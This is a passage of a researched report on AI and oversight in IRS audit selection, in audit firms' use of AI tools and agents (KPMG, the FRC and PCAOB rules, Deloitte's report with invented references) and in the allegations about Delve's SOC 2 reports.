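| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Ranking returns by all underpaid tax reverses the gap. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, but its results closely resemble those of the model that predicts overclaimed credits, and official documents describe the Dependent Database as a way to find people who do not qualify for credits. The kind of error the IRS looked for therefore seems to be a major cause of the gap. The choice between the probability and the size of credit errors, as in the first comparison of A and B, was not a major cause.

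Black and non-Black claimants tend to make different mistakes. The random audits found a wrongly claimed child on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. One likely reason is that marriage is less common among Black Americans, and an unmarried person generally cannot claim a partner's child they help support. The largest amounts of hidden business income were disproportionately on non-Black claimants' returns.

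Real differences in credit errors explain only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed the most, it would still have audited Black claimants at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than others, but the actual gap was 1.96 points. Some of the excess may come from errors in prediction. For example, the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more often missing information about the father, so the software had less evidence that a father's claim was valid.

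Changing the target would also raise the share of selected EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and these returns cost an average of $369.70 each to audit. By the study's figures, each audit would cost about $310 more and find about $4,200 more in underpaid tax. This is worthwhile if the IRS can pay for the extra examiners. With a fixed budget, it could do only about a tenth as many audits, and ten cheap audits could well find more money than one expensive one. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first, and suggest that it might later handle more business cases by post.

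### What examiners cannot see

In the simulations, 89% of the returns chosen for predicted credit overclaims contained some underpayment, as did 90% of those chosen for predicted total underpayment. Yet selecting on predicted overclaims picks Black claimants 2.6 times as often as others, while selecting on predicted total underpayment picks them about a quarter as often. An examiner working through the selected returns would have no reason to suspect this difference, and the no-change rate would not reveal it either.

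To notice the pattern, the examiner would need to know the taxpayers' race and see the returns the software did not select, including the one from the business owner who hid far more than the person under audit. GAO reports that examiners also do not help write the selection rules.

Through its National Research Program, the IRS also selects a random sample of returns and examines them almost line by line. These made up only about 2% of the audits of 2014 returns, but they include returns that the software would have passed. Researchers can therefore test any selection rule on the sample and count what it would miss. They can also compare people who underpaid by similar amounts. Elzayn and colleagues did this and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of underpayment.

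Even line-by-line audits miss a lot of underreported tax. GAO notes that the IRS nearly doubles its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, to allow for errors that its examiners did not detect in these audits. The IRS had not studied why examiners missed them. Earlier research suggests that the missed errors are concentrated among people with very high incomes, so they probably matter less for comparisons between EITC claimants. The IRS has also been testing AI to choose the research sample. This could make the audits more efficient, but the sample will remain a fair check only if every return, including those that look harmless, keeps a known chance of selection.

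### The IRS's response

The IRS confirmed the racial gap in its own research and named incomplete family records and outdated models as likely causes. In September 2023 its commissioner, Danny Werfel, wrote to Congress about the changes the agency was making. According to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), these included a new way of using information about where children live and trials of two other selection methods. Werfel also promised substantially fewer audits by mail of certain refundable credits, starting in fiscal year 2024.

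The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024. In trials, it had a lower no-change rate than the old one and picked largely different returns. But GAO found that it also picked many cases that ended because the taxpayer did not reply or sent too little proof, which the IRS counts as changes. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the model is better at finding mistakes. The advisory committee's members said they lacked the data to judge whether the changes would reduce the gap.

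They also could not verify another of the IRS's explanations, that Black taxpayers are audited more often because of dishonest or careless tax preparers. The IRS estimates that Black taxpayers made up 26% of the EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all EITC claimants. This difference is too small to explain by itself an audit rate about three times as high.

GAO made six recommendations to the IRS, including calculating its no-change rate without the unanswered cases and checking its selection system for demographic bias. The IRS agreed to all six. GAO still listed them all as open in July 2026, although the latest IRS replies on its list were from January 2025.

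### More AI and fewer examiners

The IRS then lost much of the staff it would need for more complex audits. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, and Sahadi adds that just over a quarter of its tax examiners and revenue agents left. The agency has hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026) reports that its headcount has hardly changed.

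Frank Bisignano, who now runs the IRS, told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency was using AI to identify fraud and other high-risk areas more accurately. Better selection could spare honest taxpayers an audit, but Sahadi also reports that AI could increase the number of postal audits. An agency with more flagged returns and fewer experienced examiners has an obvious reason to choose the $23 audit over the $370 one, regardless of which returns its ranking is meant to find.

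Staff cuts have also affected the AI projects. According to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*, one official told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model trained to flag returns because it might no longer have the staff to audit them. Others warned that fewer audits would provide less data for training future models. In 2025, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) published *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, on using audit results to improve the selection models. Results from ordinary audits would help a model better detect the errors it already looks for but would not reveal the ones it misses.

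ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* summarises a September 2026 TIGTA report on five AI tools that help the IRS choose its cases. Two of the tools had no documented assessment of their impact, and four had no records of tests of their data. Staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use, but outsiders cannot confirm this without records. An internal web page advised users not to rely on the tools' underlying database in place of the original records for operational decisions. The IRS agreed to complete the impact assessments by November 2026.

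## AI in financial audits and assurance reports

Auditors are supposed to gather their own evidence about a company's accounts and keep enough of it for another auditor to follow their reasoning. They would not normally accept a company's word for an undocumented check, such as the one IRS staff said they had made on their data. Audit firms now use AI for part of this work, so they need similar evidence about their own tools.

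### What an auditor has to establish

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside audit firm gives investors and lenders an opinion on them. The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is an error or fraud, and it is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. For a company with £100 million in annual profit, an auditor might set the threshold for materiality at about £5 million.

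International auditing standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence for the auditor's opinion. Sufficient refers to the amount of evidence, and appropriate to its relevance and reliability. Suppose a company records a £10 million sale on the last day of its financial year. The contract shows the price but not whether the goods had left the warehouse by midnight, and ten similar contracts would not help. A delivery note would help establish when the goods left. A confirmation that the customer sends directly to the auditor is usually more reliable than a document the company provides.

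The standards also require professional scepticism, a questioning attitude towards the evidence and what managers say. A sceptical auditor would ask why such a large sale came so late in the year and whether the customer has a private right to return the goods. In the UK, one senior auditor signs the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. That person can't have read every document, so the signature depends on the work of junior staff and, increasingly, of software.

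### Testing a whole ledger

Auditors have traditionally tested samples because a large company's ledger can hold millions of entries, but software can score all of them. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) describes a KPMG tool that scans millions of entries for anomalies, and Deloitte's use of AI to review board minutes and complex contracts.

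An invented example shows how much this could help. A ledger has a million entries, 50 of them fraudulent, and the auditors have time to examine 200. If they pick the 200 at random, they have about a 1% chance of including a fraudulent entry. Suppose instead that a tool flags 5,000 entries, including 40 of the 50 fraudulent ones, and the auditors pick their 200 at random from the flagged entries. Their chance of including at least one fraudulent entry rises to about 80%.

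The real gain is smaller, because auditors have long chosen ledger entries by looking for warning signs, such as weekend postings, rather than at random. Although the tool in the example scored every entry, people examined only one in 5,000. They never looked at 4,800 of the flagged entries or at the ten fraudulent entries that the tool failed to flag. An audit firm could truthfully advertise this arrangement as a test of the "whole ledger".

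Even a perfect scan of the ledger would miss anything the company never entered, such as an unpaid bill. Auditors look for these omissions in other documents, and firms are automating that work too. KPMG (2025) announced AI agents to match expenses with supporting documents and search for unrecorded liabilities. Agents are programs that carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. KPMG also introduced a tool that helps auditors complete checklists of what a company must disclose. ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026) reports that EY has rolled out agents across its global audits.

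ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* cites an August 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 93% of audit leaders reported using AI in some way, but only 30% used it for audit testing or for writing audit code. More used it to do research, think of possible risks or draft reports.

### How firms approve their tools

For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, examined how the country's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) decide whether a tool is fit for use. FRC staff read the firms' policies, met each firm and looked at a small sample of tools.

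All six firms tested tools before releasing them to audit teams, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. Most had well-established procedures for this. After release, none formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Where firms monitored use, they mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically so they could manage software licences.

Audit quality is hard to measure, which may partly explain the gap. If a company's accounts are sound, a careless audit ends with the same clean opinion as a careful one. Comparing audits done with and without a tool would be misleading if teams chose the tool for their easier clients. A firm could learn more by planting known errors in a copy of an old ledger and having some teams review it with the tool and others without it.

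The FRC also found smaller weaknesses. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form, while the others said they covered limitations in training or guidance. Some older tools had never gone through the formal approval process. Firms generally relied on blocking unauthorised downloads and removing old versions, and did not check whether audit teams were using only approved, current tools. Most formally re-approved a tool only when somebody changed it, and usually relied on the person responsible for it to notice that the change mattered. One firm required a new approval at least every three years.

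The firms also accepted that their procedures might not cover risks specific to AI, such as unsuitable training data or results that nobody can explain. They were planning to add to these procedures, and the FRC urged them to hurry because audit teams were already using such tools. But the firms answered in writing in spring 2024, when they used generative AI for chatbots and similar aids but not yet in the tools the FRC was reviewing. They may have closed some of these gaps since.

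Firms keep the records of a tool's general approval centrally, apart from the files on individual audits. FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) confirms that auditors must document their use of AI tools on the audit file, but need not include everything the firm knows about how a tool was developed and how it works. This saves each team from copying the same test results, but an outsider who reads only the file may learn what the tool found in one company's ledger without learning how often the tool is wrong.

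### When software plans the work

In March 2026 the FRC issued its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). It was the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

The FRC distinguishes three ways an AI tool can damage an audit. Its output may be deficient, an auditor may misuse a good output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff follow instructions. Misuse of a good output is easy to overlook. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises only the lease-related parts. An auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contract could miss an important clause elsewhere, even though the tool worked as intended.

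An auditor's instructions can lead an AI tool to produce deficient output. For example, an auditor might ask a tool to judge each of a company's internal controls and then combine the results. If the auditor doesn't also tell it to look for weaknesses that the controls share, its overall verdict may be too favourable. Five controls may each look sound on their own even though one employee can override all of them. An auditor can also cause errors by uploading last year's memo about the company without noticing that part of it is out of date.

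Agents add further risks because one language model, which the FRC calls the orchestrator, often plans the work and combines the results. If it misinterprets the goal, every later step may address the wrong question. It may also lose track of the goal during a long task, because it must repeatedly compress earlier instructions to fit the limited amount of text it can process at once.

Small error rates can also compound as agents pass work to each other. Suppose an audit task has five steps and each is right 98% of the time. If an error at any step spoils the result and the errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 90% of the time. A reviewer who sees only a well-written conclusion would have to trace it back through all five steps to find an error.

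The FRC's definition of a human in the loop allows much less checking than that. It covers a person who "directs, authorises or reviews" what the system does while it runs. With an agent, that person might set the goal and review the work only at certain points. This realistically describes how people use agents, but a firm could apply the same label to a manager who reads every source document and to one who approves a finished draft.

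FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four sources of confidence in a tool's output: its design, the firm's approval process, staff training and governance, and human review. It does not prescribe how much of each is enough, leaving that to professional judgement. ACCA's summary, *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, stresses that the human auditor remains accountable in every case. Similarly, in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*, FRC chief executive Richard Moriarty described the regulator's role as overseeing the people responsible for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves.

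This accountability gives firms a strong reason to be careful, since the FRC can fine them millions of pounds. But it works mostly after something has gone wrong, and a missed misstatement may stay hidden for years.

### KPMG's parallel audit

KPMG gave AI agents a much larger role in 2026, when it tried them on every phase of an audit of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized firms on the London Stock Exchange. More than 100 agents reviewed the company's financial statements while KPMG's accountants carried out the normal audit, and only the accountants' audit counted towards KPMG's official opinion.

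According to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, the agents in the trial gathered, analysed and documented data, and drafted conclusions and observations. They also passed work to each other and suggested next steps. The staff set the agents' objectives and supplied information about the business and earlier audits. People also checked the work periodically and challenged the agents' conclusions before an audit partner signed off the experimental opinion.

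Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that in several cases the AI went "so much deeper" than the regular team and sometimes asked "better questions". In one area, an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to step in. It is unclear which regulations these were, how staff noticed, or whether the error would have affected the opinion. ITPro asked KPMG for more details but had not received a reply by publication.

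A parallel audit is a good design for a first test. It tests the agents on a real company's messy records without making investors depend on the agents, and it gives KPMG two sets of findings to compare. PwC has also run several such tests. KPMG, however, has reported only general impressions of its results. It chose the company, ran both audits and judged which questions were better, and it hopes to sell AI-based audits to its clients.

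The single reported failure is also hard to interpret. KPMG mentioned only this one, and staff could report only the failures they noticed. If they checked the agents' work periodically, they may have missed others between checks.

KPMG could use the two sets of findings to estimate how many problems both audits missed. Suppose the ordinary team found 20 real problems in the accounts and the agents found 24, including 16 of the team's 20. The agents caught 80% of what the team found. If they also caught 80% of all the problems, there were 30 in total. The two audits together found 28, leaving two that neither found.

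This method assumes that people and agents miss things independently of each other. A well-hidden fraud is probably hard for both to find, so the true number missed would be higher than the estimate. KPMG's agents also started with information from earlier audits, so they could have inherited those auditors' blind spots. Even so, publishing these counts, with an outside auditor deciding which findings were real, would give readers far more information about the agents than a few examples of good questions.

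Burnet said that the system offers "full visibility and full traceability", with a record of which characters in a document an agent used and when. Such a log would help an inspector trace a conclusion back to an invoice, but it does not show that a member of staff did so. In 2013 the US audit regulator warned that a sign-off by itself is little evidence of an effective review, and this applies equally to a partner who signs the work of 100 agents.

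KPMG also declined to disclose how many people took part, which makes it difficult to tell how closely they supervised the system. Two partners and a director worked with senior managers and junior staff to build and run it. A team that large might give one audit far more attention than it could give each of the thousands KPMG performs. The firm plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. Burnet said the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, and that few companies had clean enough data.

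### Advice from the auditor's software

An AI tool that reads all of a company's contracts may find information unrelated to the accuracy of the accounts, such as evidence that the company pays more for freight than its other suppliers' prices would justify. Sharing this with the managers might help them, but it could conflict with the auditor's duty to judge their figures from outside.

On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on sharing such findings, which it calls insights. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists four threats to the auditor's independence. In the freight example, an auditor that recommends a new supplier comes close to helping run the company, which is the management threat. An auditor that later checks the savings from its own recommendation is reviewing its own work. Regular advice on unrelated subjects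 can make the auditor look too friendly with managers. The fourth threat is self-interest, because a firm that displays a clever tool may appear to be advertising for more business.

Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reports that the risk to auditor independence is greater when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit. The guidance also covers auditors who give a company access to the technology to produce its own insights. It adds no new requirements and does not ban AI. Auditors can still report weaknesses in internal controls, as auditing standards already require, and they need not write a formal assessment of every insight.

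These rules protect the reviewer's willingness to disagree, much as the rules on a vendor's fee would in Medicare's pilot. An audit firm that wants to sell its technology to a client, or win other work with it, has a commercial reason to present the technology as reliable. That could make it harder for a junior auditor to report the tool's errors.

### The American rules

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has written binding requirements on a narrower subject, technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to examine electronic information. It added them to its auditing standards in June 2024, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the changes that August. The PCAOB set them to apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company whose financial year is the calendar year, they first affect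 the audit of its 2026 accounts.

One change affects how auditors handle items their software flags. Suppose the auditors in the ledger example examine 200 flagged entries and find two false sales, both from the same subsidiary. Even after the two entries are corrected, the auditors must consider whether the sales point to a weakness in the company's controls or a risk they had not recognised, and whether to change the rest of the audit.

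Another change requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic documents that come from outside the company but reach the auditor through it, such as a bank statement in a PDF file. This includes evaluating whether the company could have altered them, which matters more as AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce. The PCAOB also clarified that a procedure used for several purposes, such as finding risks and testing a balance, must achieve each of them. For example, a scan that shows where fraud might be does not necessarily provide enough evidence that a revenue figure is right.

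These amendments deal with the evidence, whatever software produced it, so they are less likely to go out of date than the FRC's guidance. They give a firm building an agent less practical help, though, because unlike the guidance they do not cover how an agent can misread its goal or how errors build up between models.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Audit firms also produce assurance reports, in which they examine something other than accounts, such as a computer system. In late 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework consists of rules and software that can suspend jobseekers' welfare payments when they miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025.

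Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works, some credited to real academics. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment about Robodebt, the government's earlier welfare debt scheme.

In October 2025 the department published a corrected version. It removed the false quotation and more than a dozen references, and included a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not publicly blame the errors on AI, but language models are well known for inventing references. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

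Several ordinary checks should have caught the errors in Deloitte's report. The simplest was to look up each of the about 140 references in the original version, which would have taken less than 12 hours at five minutes each. The court judgment it cited was public, and anyone who searched the judgment would have seen that the quotation wasn't there. A lawyer who knew the Robodebt cases might have been suspicious without searching, because the report also misspelled the judge's name. The final reviewer at Deloitte could have asked a colleague to trace a few claims to their sources before approving the report.

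The department could also have caught the errors, because it received the report before publishing it. The original version did not disclose that Deloitte had used generative AI. If it had disclosed this, officials would have had a clear reason to check the references first.

More seriously, Rudge said that Deloitte's corrections had in some places replaced a single false reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim had not come from any particular source. If so, somebody seems to have written the conclusion first and looked for support afterwards, whereas an auditor is supposed to gather evidence before reaching a conclusion. Checking that each cited work exists would not catch this. A reviewer would have to read the work and decide whether it supports the claim.

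The report's main findings may still be correct. One was that the department could not properly trace the rules in its software back to the law, and Deloitte could have established this from the department's own records. But readers could not easily tell which parts of the report had a sound basis, and people's welfare payments depended on the system under review.

### Fuller coverage and the loss of junior work

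AI is easiest to justify in audits when people can check its output quickly. An auditor can compare a flagged entry with an invoice in minutes. A good question is useful whether it came from a person or a tool, and one that leads nowhere wastes only a little time. An AI-drafted conclusion is riskier because, like an AI summary of a medical record, it can leave out something important without any sign that it is missing.

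Clients share some of these doubts. The Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, found that 23% of audit committee chairs had "limited" confidence in AI, according to The Irish Times. Their concerns included hallucinations and auditors relying too much on the tool and becoming less sceptical. Auditors can also rely on AI too little, as in the experiment where they gave less weight to evidence when it came from their firm's AI system.

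Audit firms could spend the time AI saves on reading more of the flagged entries, or they could use it to cut costs. KPMG acknowledged "clear time-saving opportunities" but declined to say whether clients would pay less. KPMG International has already negotiated lower fees from its own auditor by arguing that AI will make the work cheaper. If other companies do the same, less of the saved time will go into checking.

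Firms may also lose the work through which auditors learn. Traditionally, a few senior staff have supervised large teams of junior accountants who compare invoices with ledgers and read contracts. The work is repetitive, but it shows trainees what normal records look like, which helps them recognise abnormal ones. ITPro reports that KPMG and PwC sharply reduced graduate recruitment in 2025, though it does not establish how much of the reduction was due to AI.

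The effect would take years to appear. The partners and managers who challenged the agents in KPMG's trial trained on conventional audits, but the people who will do that job in the 2040s are joining the firms now. The FRC recognises that AI could erode human expertise over time, but treats this as a risk to the firm as an organisation and leaves it outside its guidance on audit quality. That is a significant omission for long-term audit quality, because the guidance relies on people to notice when a tool is wrong.

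Moriarty is more optimistic. He told City AM that accountancy loses low-level tasks with every change in technology and has to reinvent the parts that add value, and he called on firms to develop a compelling vision for the next generation. He has a point, since a trainee who investigates 200 suspicious entries may learn more than one who ticks off 200 ordinary invoices. But she might learn to recognise only the kinds of problem the tool already flags.

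Firms could keep some manual review to train junior auditors and test their AI tools. If a tool reads 1,000 contracts, trainees could read 50 of them, chosen at random, without seeing its results. A senior auditor would then compare the trainees' findings with the tool's and settle any differences, which would give the firm an estimate of how much the tool misses. If the tool had missed an important clause in one contract in ten, the trainees' sample would contain about five of those contracts.

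## The Delve allegations about security and HIPAA compliance reports

Readers of Deloitte's report could look up its references themselves, but a company that wants to store data with a software supplier usually can't inspect the supplier's systems, so it asks for a report by an outside auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a US start-up whose software helps companies prepare for these audits, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies the accusation, and no court, regulator or professional body appears to have ruled on it by December 2026.

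### What a SOC 2 report contains

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report covers how a company protects the data it handles. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria. A control is any procedure or technical setting meant to prevent a problem. For example, a company might close an employee's account on the day she leaves.

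The company's managers describe their system and sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria. An independent accounting firm then tests the controls, lists each test with its result, and signs an opinion, known as an attestation. A SOC 2 report is one firm's opinion about one company, and it can include failed tests that a buyer would want to know about. It is not a certification, according to a Journal of Accountancy podcast with an AICPA vice president.

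A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. For example, a company might promise to close employees' accounts within a day of their leaving. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the procedure exists and would work if staff followed it. For a Type II report, the auditor might pick 25 of the 80 people who left during the period and compare each person's last day with the date the account closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor reports two exceptions and considers whether they change the audit opinion.

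Compliance software can collect much of the evidence for an audit. It can connect to a company's cloud account and record every day whether the databases are encrypted, or list the employees who have not finished their security training. This is more reliable than asking someone to remember to take a screenshot. But software cannot replace the auditor's judgement about which evidence to test and whether it is genuine. The auditor also has to be independent of the company and the people who set up its controls.

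Delve also helps companies comply with HIPAA, the federal law that protects health records. The US health department, which enforces HIPAA, does not recognise private certifications of compliance, and it can still find a violation at a company that has one. A hospital that receives a private HIPAA report from a supplier is therefore getting a firm's opinion that the government has not approved.

### What the leaked reports contained

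Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and raised $32 million in July 2025. They promised that AI could make companies compliant in days instead of months. In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers received an anonymous email warning that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public.

A writer who claims to work for one of those customers published the accusations the following March. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analysed 575 leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. A sentence about security software and a clumsy sentence listing "networking devices, virtual servers, etc." each appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. Both came from the section where each company is supposed to describe its own system.

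The table sets out who normally writes each main part of a report and who, on DeepDelver's account, wrote it in Delve's drafts.

| Part of the report | Normal author | Alleged author in Delve's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Auditor | Delve |
| Managers' signed statement | Company, often from a template | Company, from a template |
| Description of the system | Company | Delve, apart from a few paragraphs, a network diagram and a staff chart |
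| List of controls | Company, often with its software vendor | Delve |
| Tests and results | Auditor | Delve |

Some drafts still had blanks where the customer was to add its description and signature. According to DeepDelver, these drafts already contained the test results and the auditor's favourable conclusion. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related allegation that conclusions existed before the audit period ended.

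The identical test results are harder to explain than the shared wording. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test certain controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, none of the companies had a security incident, a significant change in a key role or a departing customer during the period. DeepDelver accepts that all of them could have avoided a security breach, but it is much less likely that none had a significant change in a key role. Even if each company had a 95% chance of going three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 would do so is less than one in 500,000. At 99%, it would be about 7%.

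All 259 reports also listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, then stated that the auditor could not test it because there had been no cyber incidents. This is a mistake, because an auditor can test whether a company has insurance by reading the policy.

DeepDelver's other claims rest more on the writer's experience as a customer. Delve's platform reportedly supplied finished minutes for board meetings that had not taken place, a risk assessment with ten ready-made risks, and records of three simulated security incidents. When some employees at the writer's company missed the start of the audit period, Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete, using the same evidence for each person. The company passed its audit. DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used one of two audit firms, and that these firms signed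 the reports without doing independent work.

### Delve's explanation

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not issue compliance reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. Delve adds that overlap between reports is to be expected because its templates come from auditors and many customers adopt the same standard controls.

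This explains why two reports might list the same controls in the same words, but not why every company would get the same test results. Delve says customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls, but it does not say whether that draft includes results.

The leaked files may all have been drafts, as Kaushik described them in an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces. If the auditors later did their own tests and replaced the standard text, the final reports could be sound. DeepDelver, however, claims that several firms signed the same template. Settling this would require comparing each draft with the signed version and with the auditor's working papers, which would show who tested what and when.

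Delve describes its board minutes, policies and forms as starting points that customers must edit. That is reasonable for policies, which set out what a company intends to do. But minutes record a meeting, so a customer who accepts finished minutes without holding the meeting has made a false record, even if Delve wrote the text. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. Customers would then bear some of the responsibility. Delve's explanation that the documents are templates does not address the claim that it marked employees' unfinished tasks as done. The company has answered that claim only with its general denial that it fakes evidence.

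In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik attributes the leak to an attacker who bought Delve's service under false pretences and stole internal data. He calls the posts a mix of fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The source's motives are a good reason to be cautious about claims that rest only on DeepDelver's word. They matter less for the text of the reports, because anyone with the files can repeat the searches. Kaushik also identifies the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own, so it is unlikely that someone invented it.

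### Events since March 2026

Delve published its denial on 20 March, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. It then offered customers free repeat audits and free penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system. In early April Kaushik apologised that Delve had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said the company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that interacted with auditors' work. Halting the automation suggests that Delve's software had been more involved in the audits than its first denial implied, though neither step is an admission that the reports were false.

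Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it at about the same time. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked, apparently unverified message in which Y Combinator's chief executive blamed a breakdown of trust. The split and the message are weak evidence about the audit reports. Delve was also accused of passing off another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own. It replied that the licence permitted commercial use and that it had substantially rebuilt the software.

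On 5 April two plaintiffs named Delve in a proposed class action in Texas over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), they allege that attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software, and released two malicious versions that were available for about 40 minutes and affected thousands of companies, including Mercor. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve, and the plaintiffs claim that Mercor relied on that report.

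The complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated reports, the same number DeepDelver counted, so it probably draws on the same leak and should not count as separate confirmation. The plaintiffs would also have to connect a false report to the breach. An honest auditor might have found the weakness that let the attackers in, or might equally have tested other controls and missed it. LiteLLM has since dropped Delve and announced a new audit through a competitor. The complaint treats this as an implicit admission that the old report was inadequate, but any company in LiteLLM's position would have had commercial reasons to switch.

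The AICPA has meanwhile tightened its checks on SOC 2 work in general. Under its peer review programme, outside accountants examine some of a firm's audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that firms are doing more SOC 2 audits and that reviewers need to identify the risks. CertPro, a compliance company, reports that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews from 1 June 2026 and that it warned firms against using the same tests for every client.

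### Why buyers accepted the reports

A start-up often needs a SOC 2 report before a large company will buy from it. DeepDelver found that quite a few of those large companies never opened the report and only recorded that it existed. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, suggests that purchasing departments may put speed ahead of rigour, especially when a supplier has a good reputation.

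Delve's customers also seem to have relied on reputation. Whenever DeepDelver's colleagues had doubts, Delve's staff claimed that large corporations accepted its reports and named well-known start-ups that used the service. Each new customer could be reassured by the others even if none of them had checked.

Delve's low price should have worried its customers. DeepDelver reports that Delve first asked for $15,000, then accepted $6,000 for help with SOC 2 and a second security standard, plus a 200-hour penetration test. If the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the software or an audit. According to DeepDelver, the customer received only an automated scan.

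Delve's AI could spread an error further, to a company's buyers. Buyers often send a supplier security questions, and Delve offered a tool that drafted the answers. DeepDelver's company used it for about 70% of one questionnaire. The tool based its answers on the company's policies, so its answers included protections that the company had promised in those policies but did not have. The 70% figure measures how many questions the tool answered, not how many answers were true, though Kaushik cites it as proof that the AI works.

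### Checks that could expose a false report

A buyer can start by checking the audit firm. SOC2Auditors, a website about choosing audit firms, recommends confirming that the firm has an active state licence, is enrolled in peer review, passed its latest review and is not under suspension. AICPA membership alone is not enough to confirm all of this. The New York State Education Department (2026) says that every firm in the state that does this kind of work must take part in peer review, including small firms that were exempt until the legislature changed the law in 2017.

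These checks would catch an unlicensed firm, but not necessarily a licensed one that signs whatever it receives. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires a review only once every three years, and a busy firm could sign hundreds of reports in that time. A peer reviewer who read only one of the leaked reports might find little wrong beyond some bad grammar and the odd result on insurance, but would have much more reason for suspicion after comparing two.

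Most buyers never get to make that comparison because suppliers share SOC 2 reports in confidence. A bank with 200 suppliers, however, could search its own collection for identical test results in minutes. Audit regulators and peer reviewers could do the same with a firm's reports. Like the racial gap in tax audits, the pattern is easy to miss when someone examines one case at a time.

A buyer with a single report can still read the tests. The insurance result should have made anyone who read them question the report. Counting the controls that the auditor could not test also helps, since a report can give a clean opinion even when some of the most important controls were untested. Mondaq's lawyers also suggest asking which systems the report covers, how old the tests are and what the supplier has changed since.

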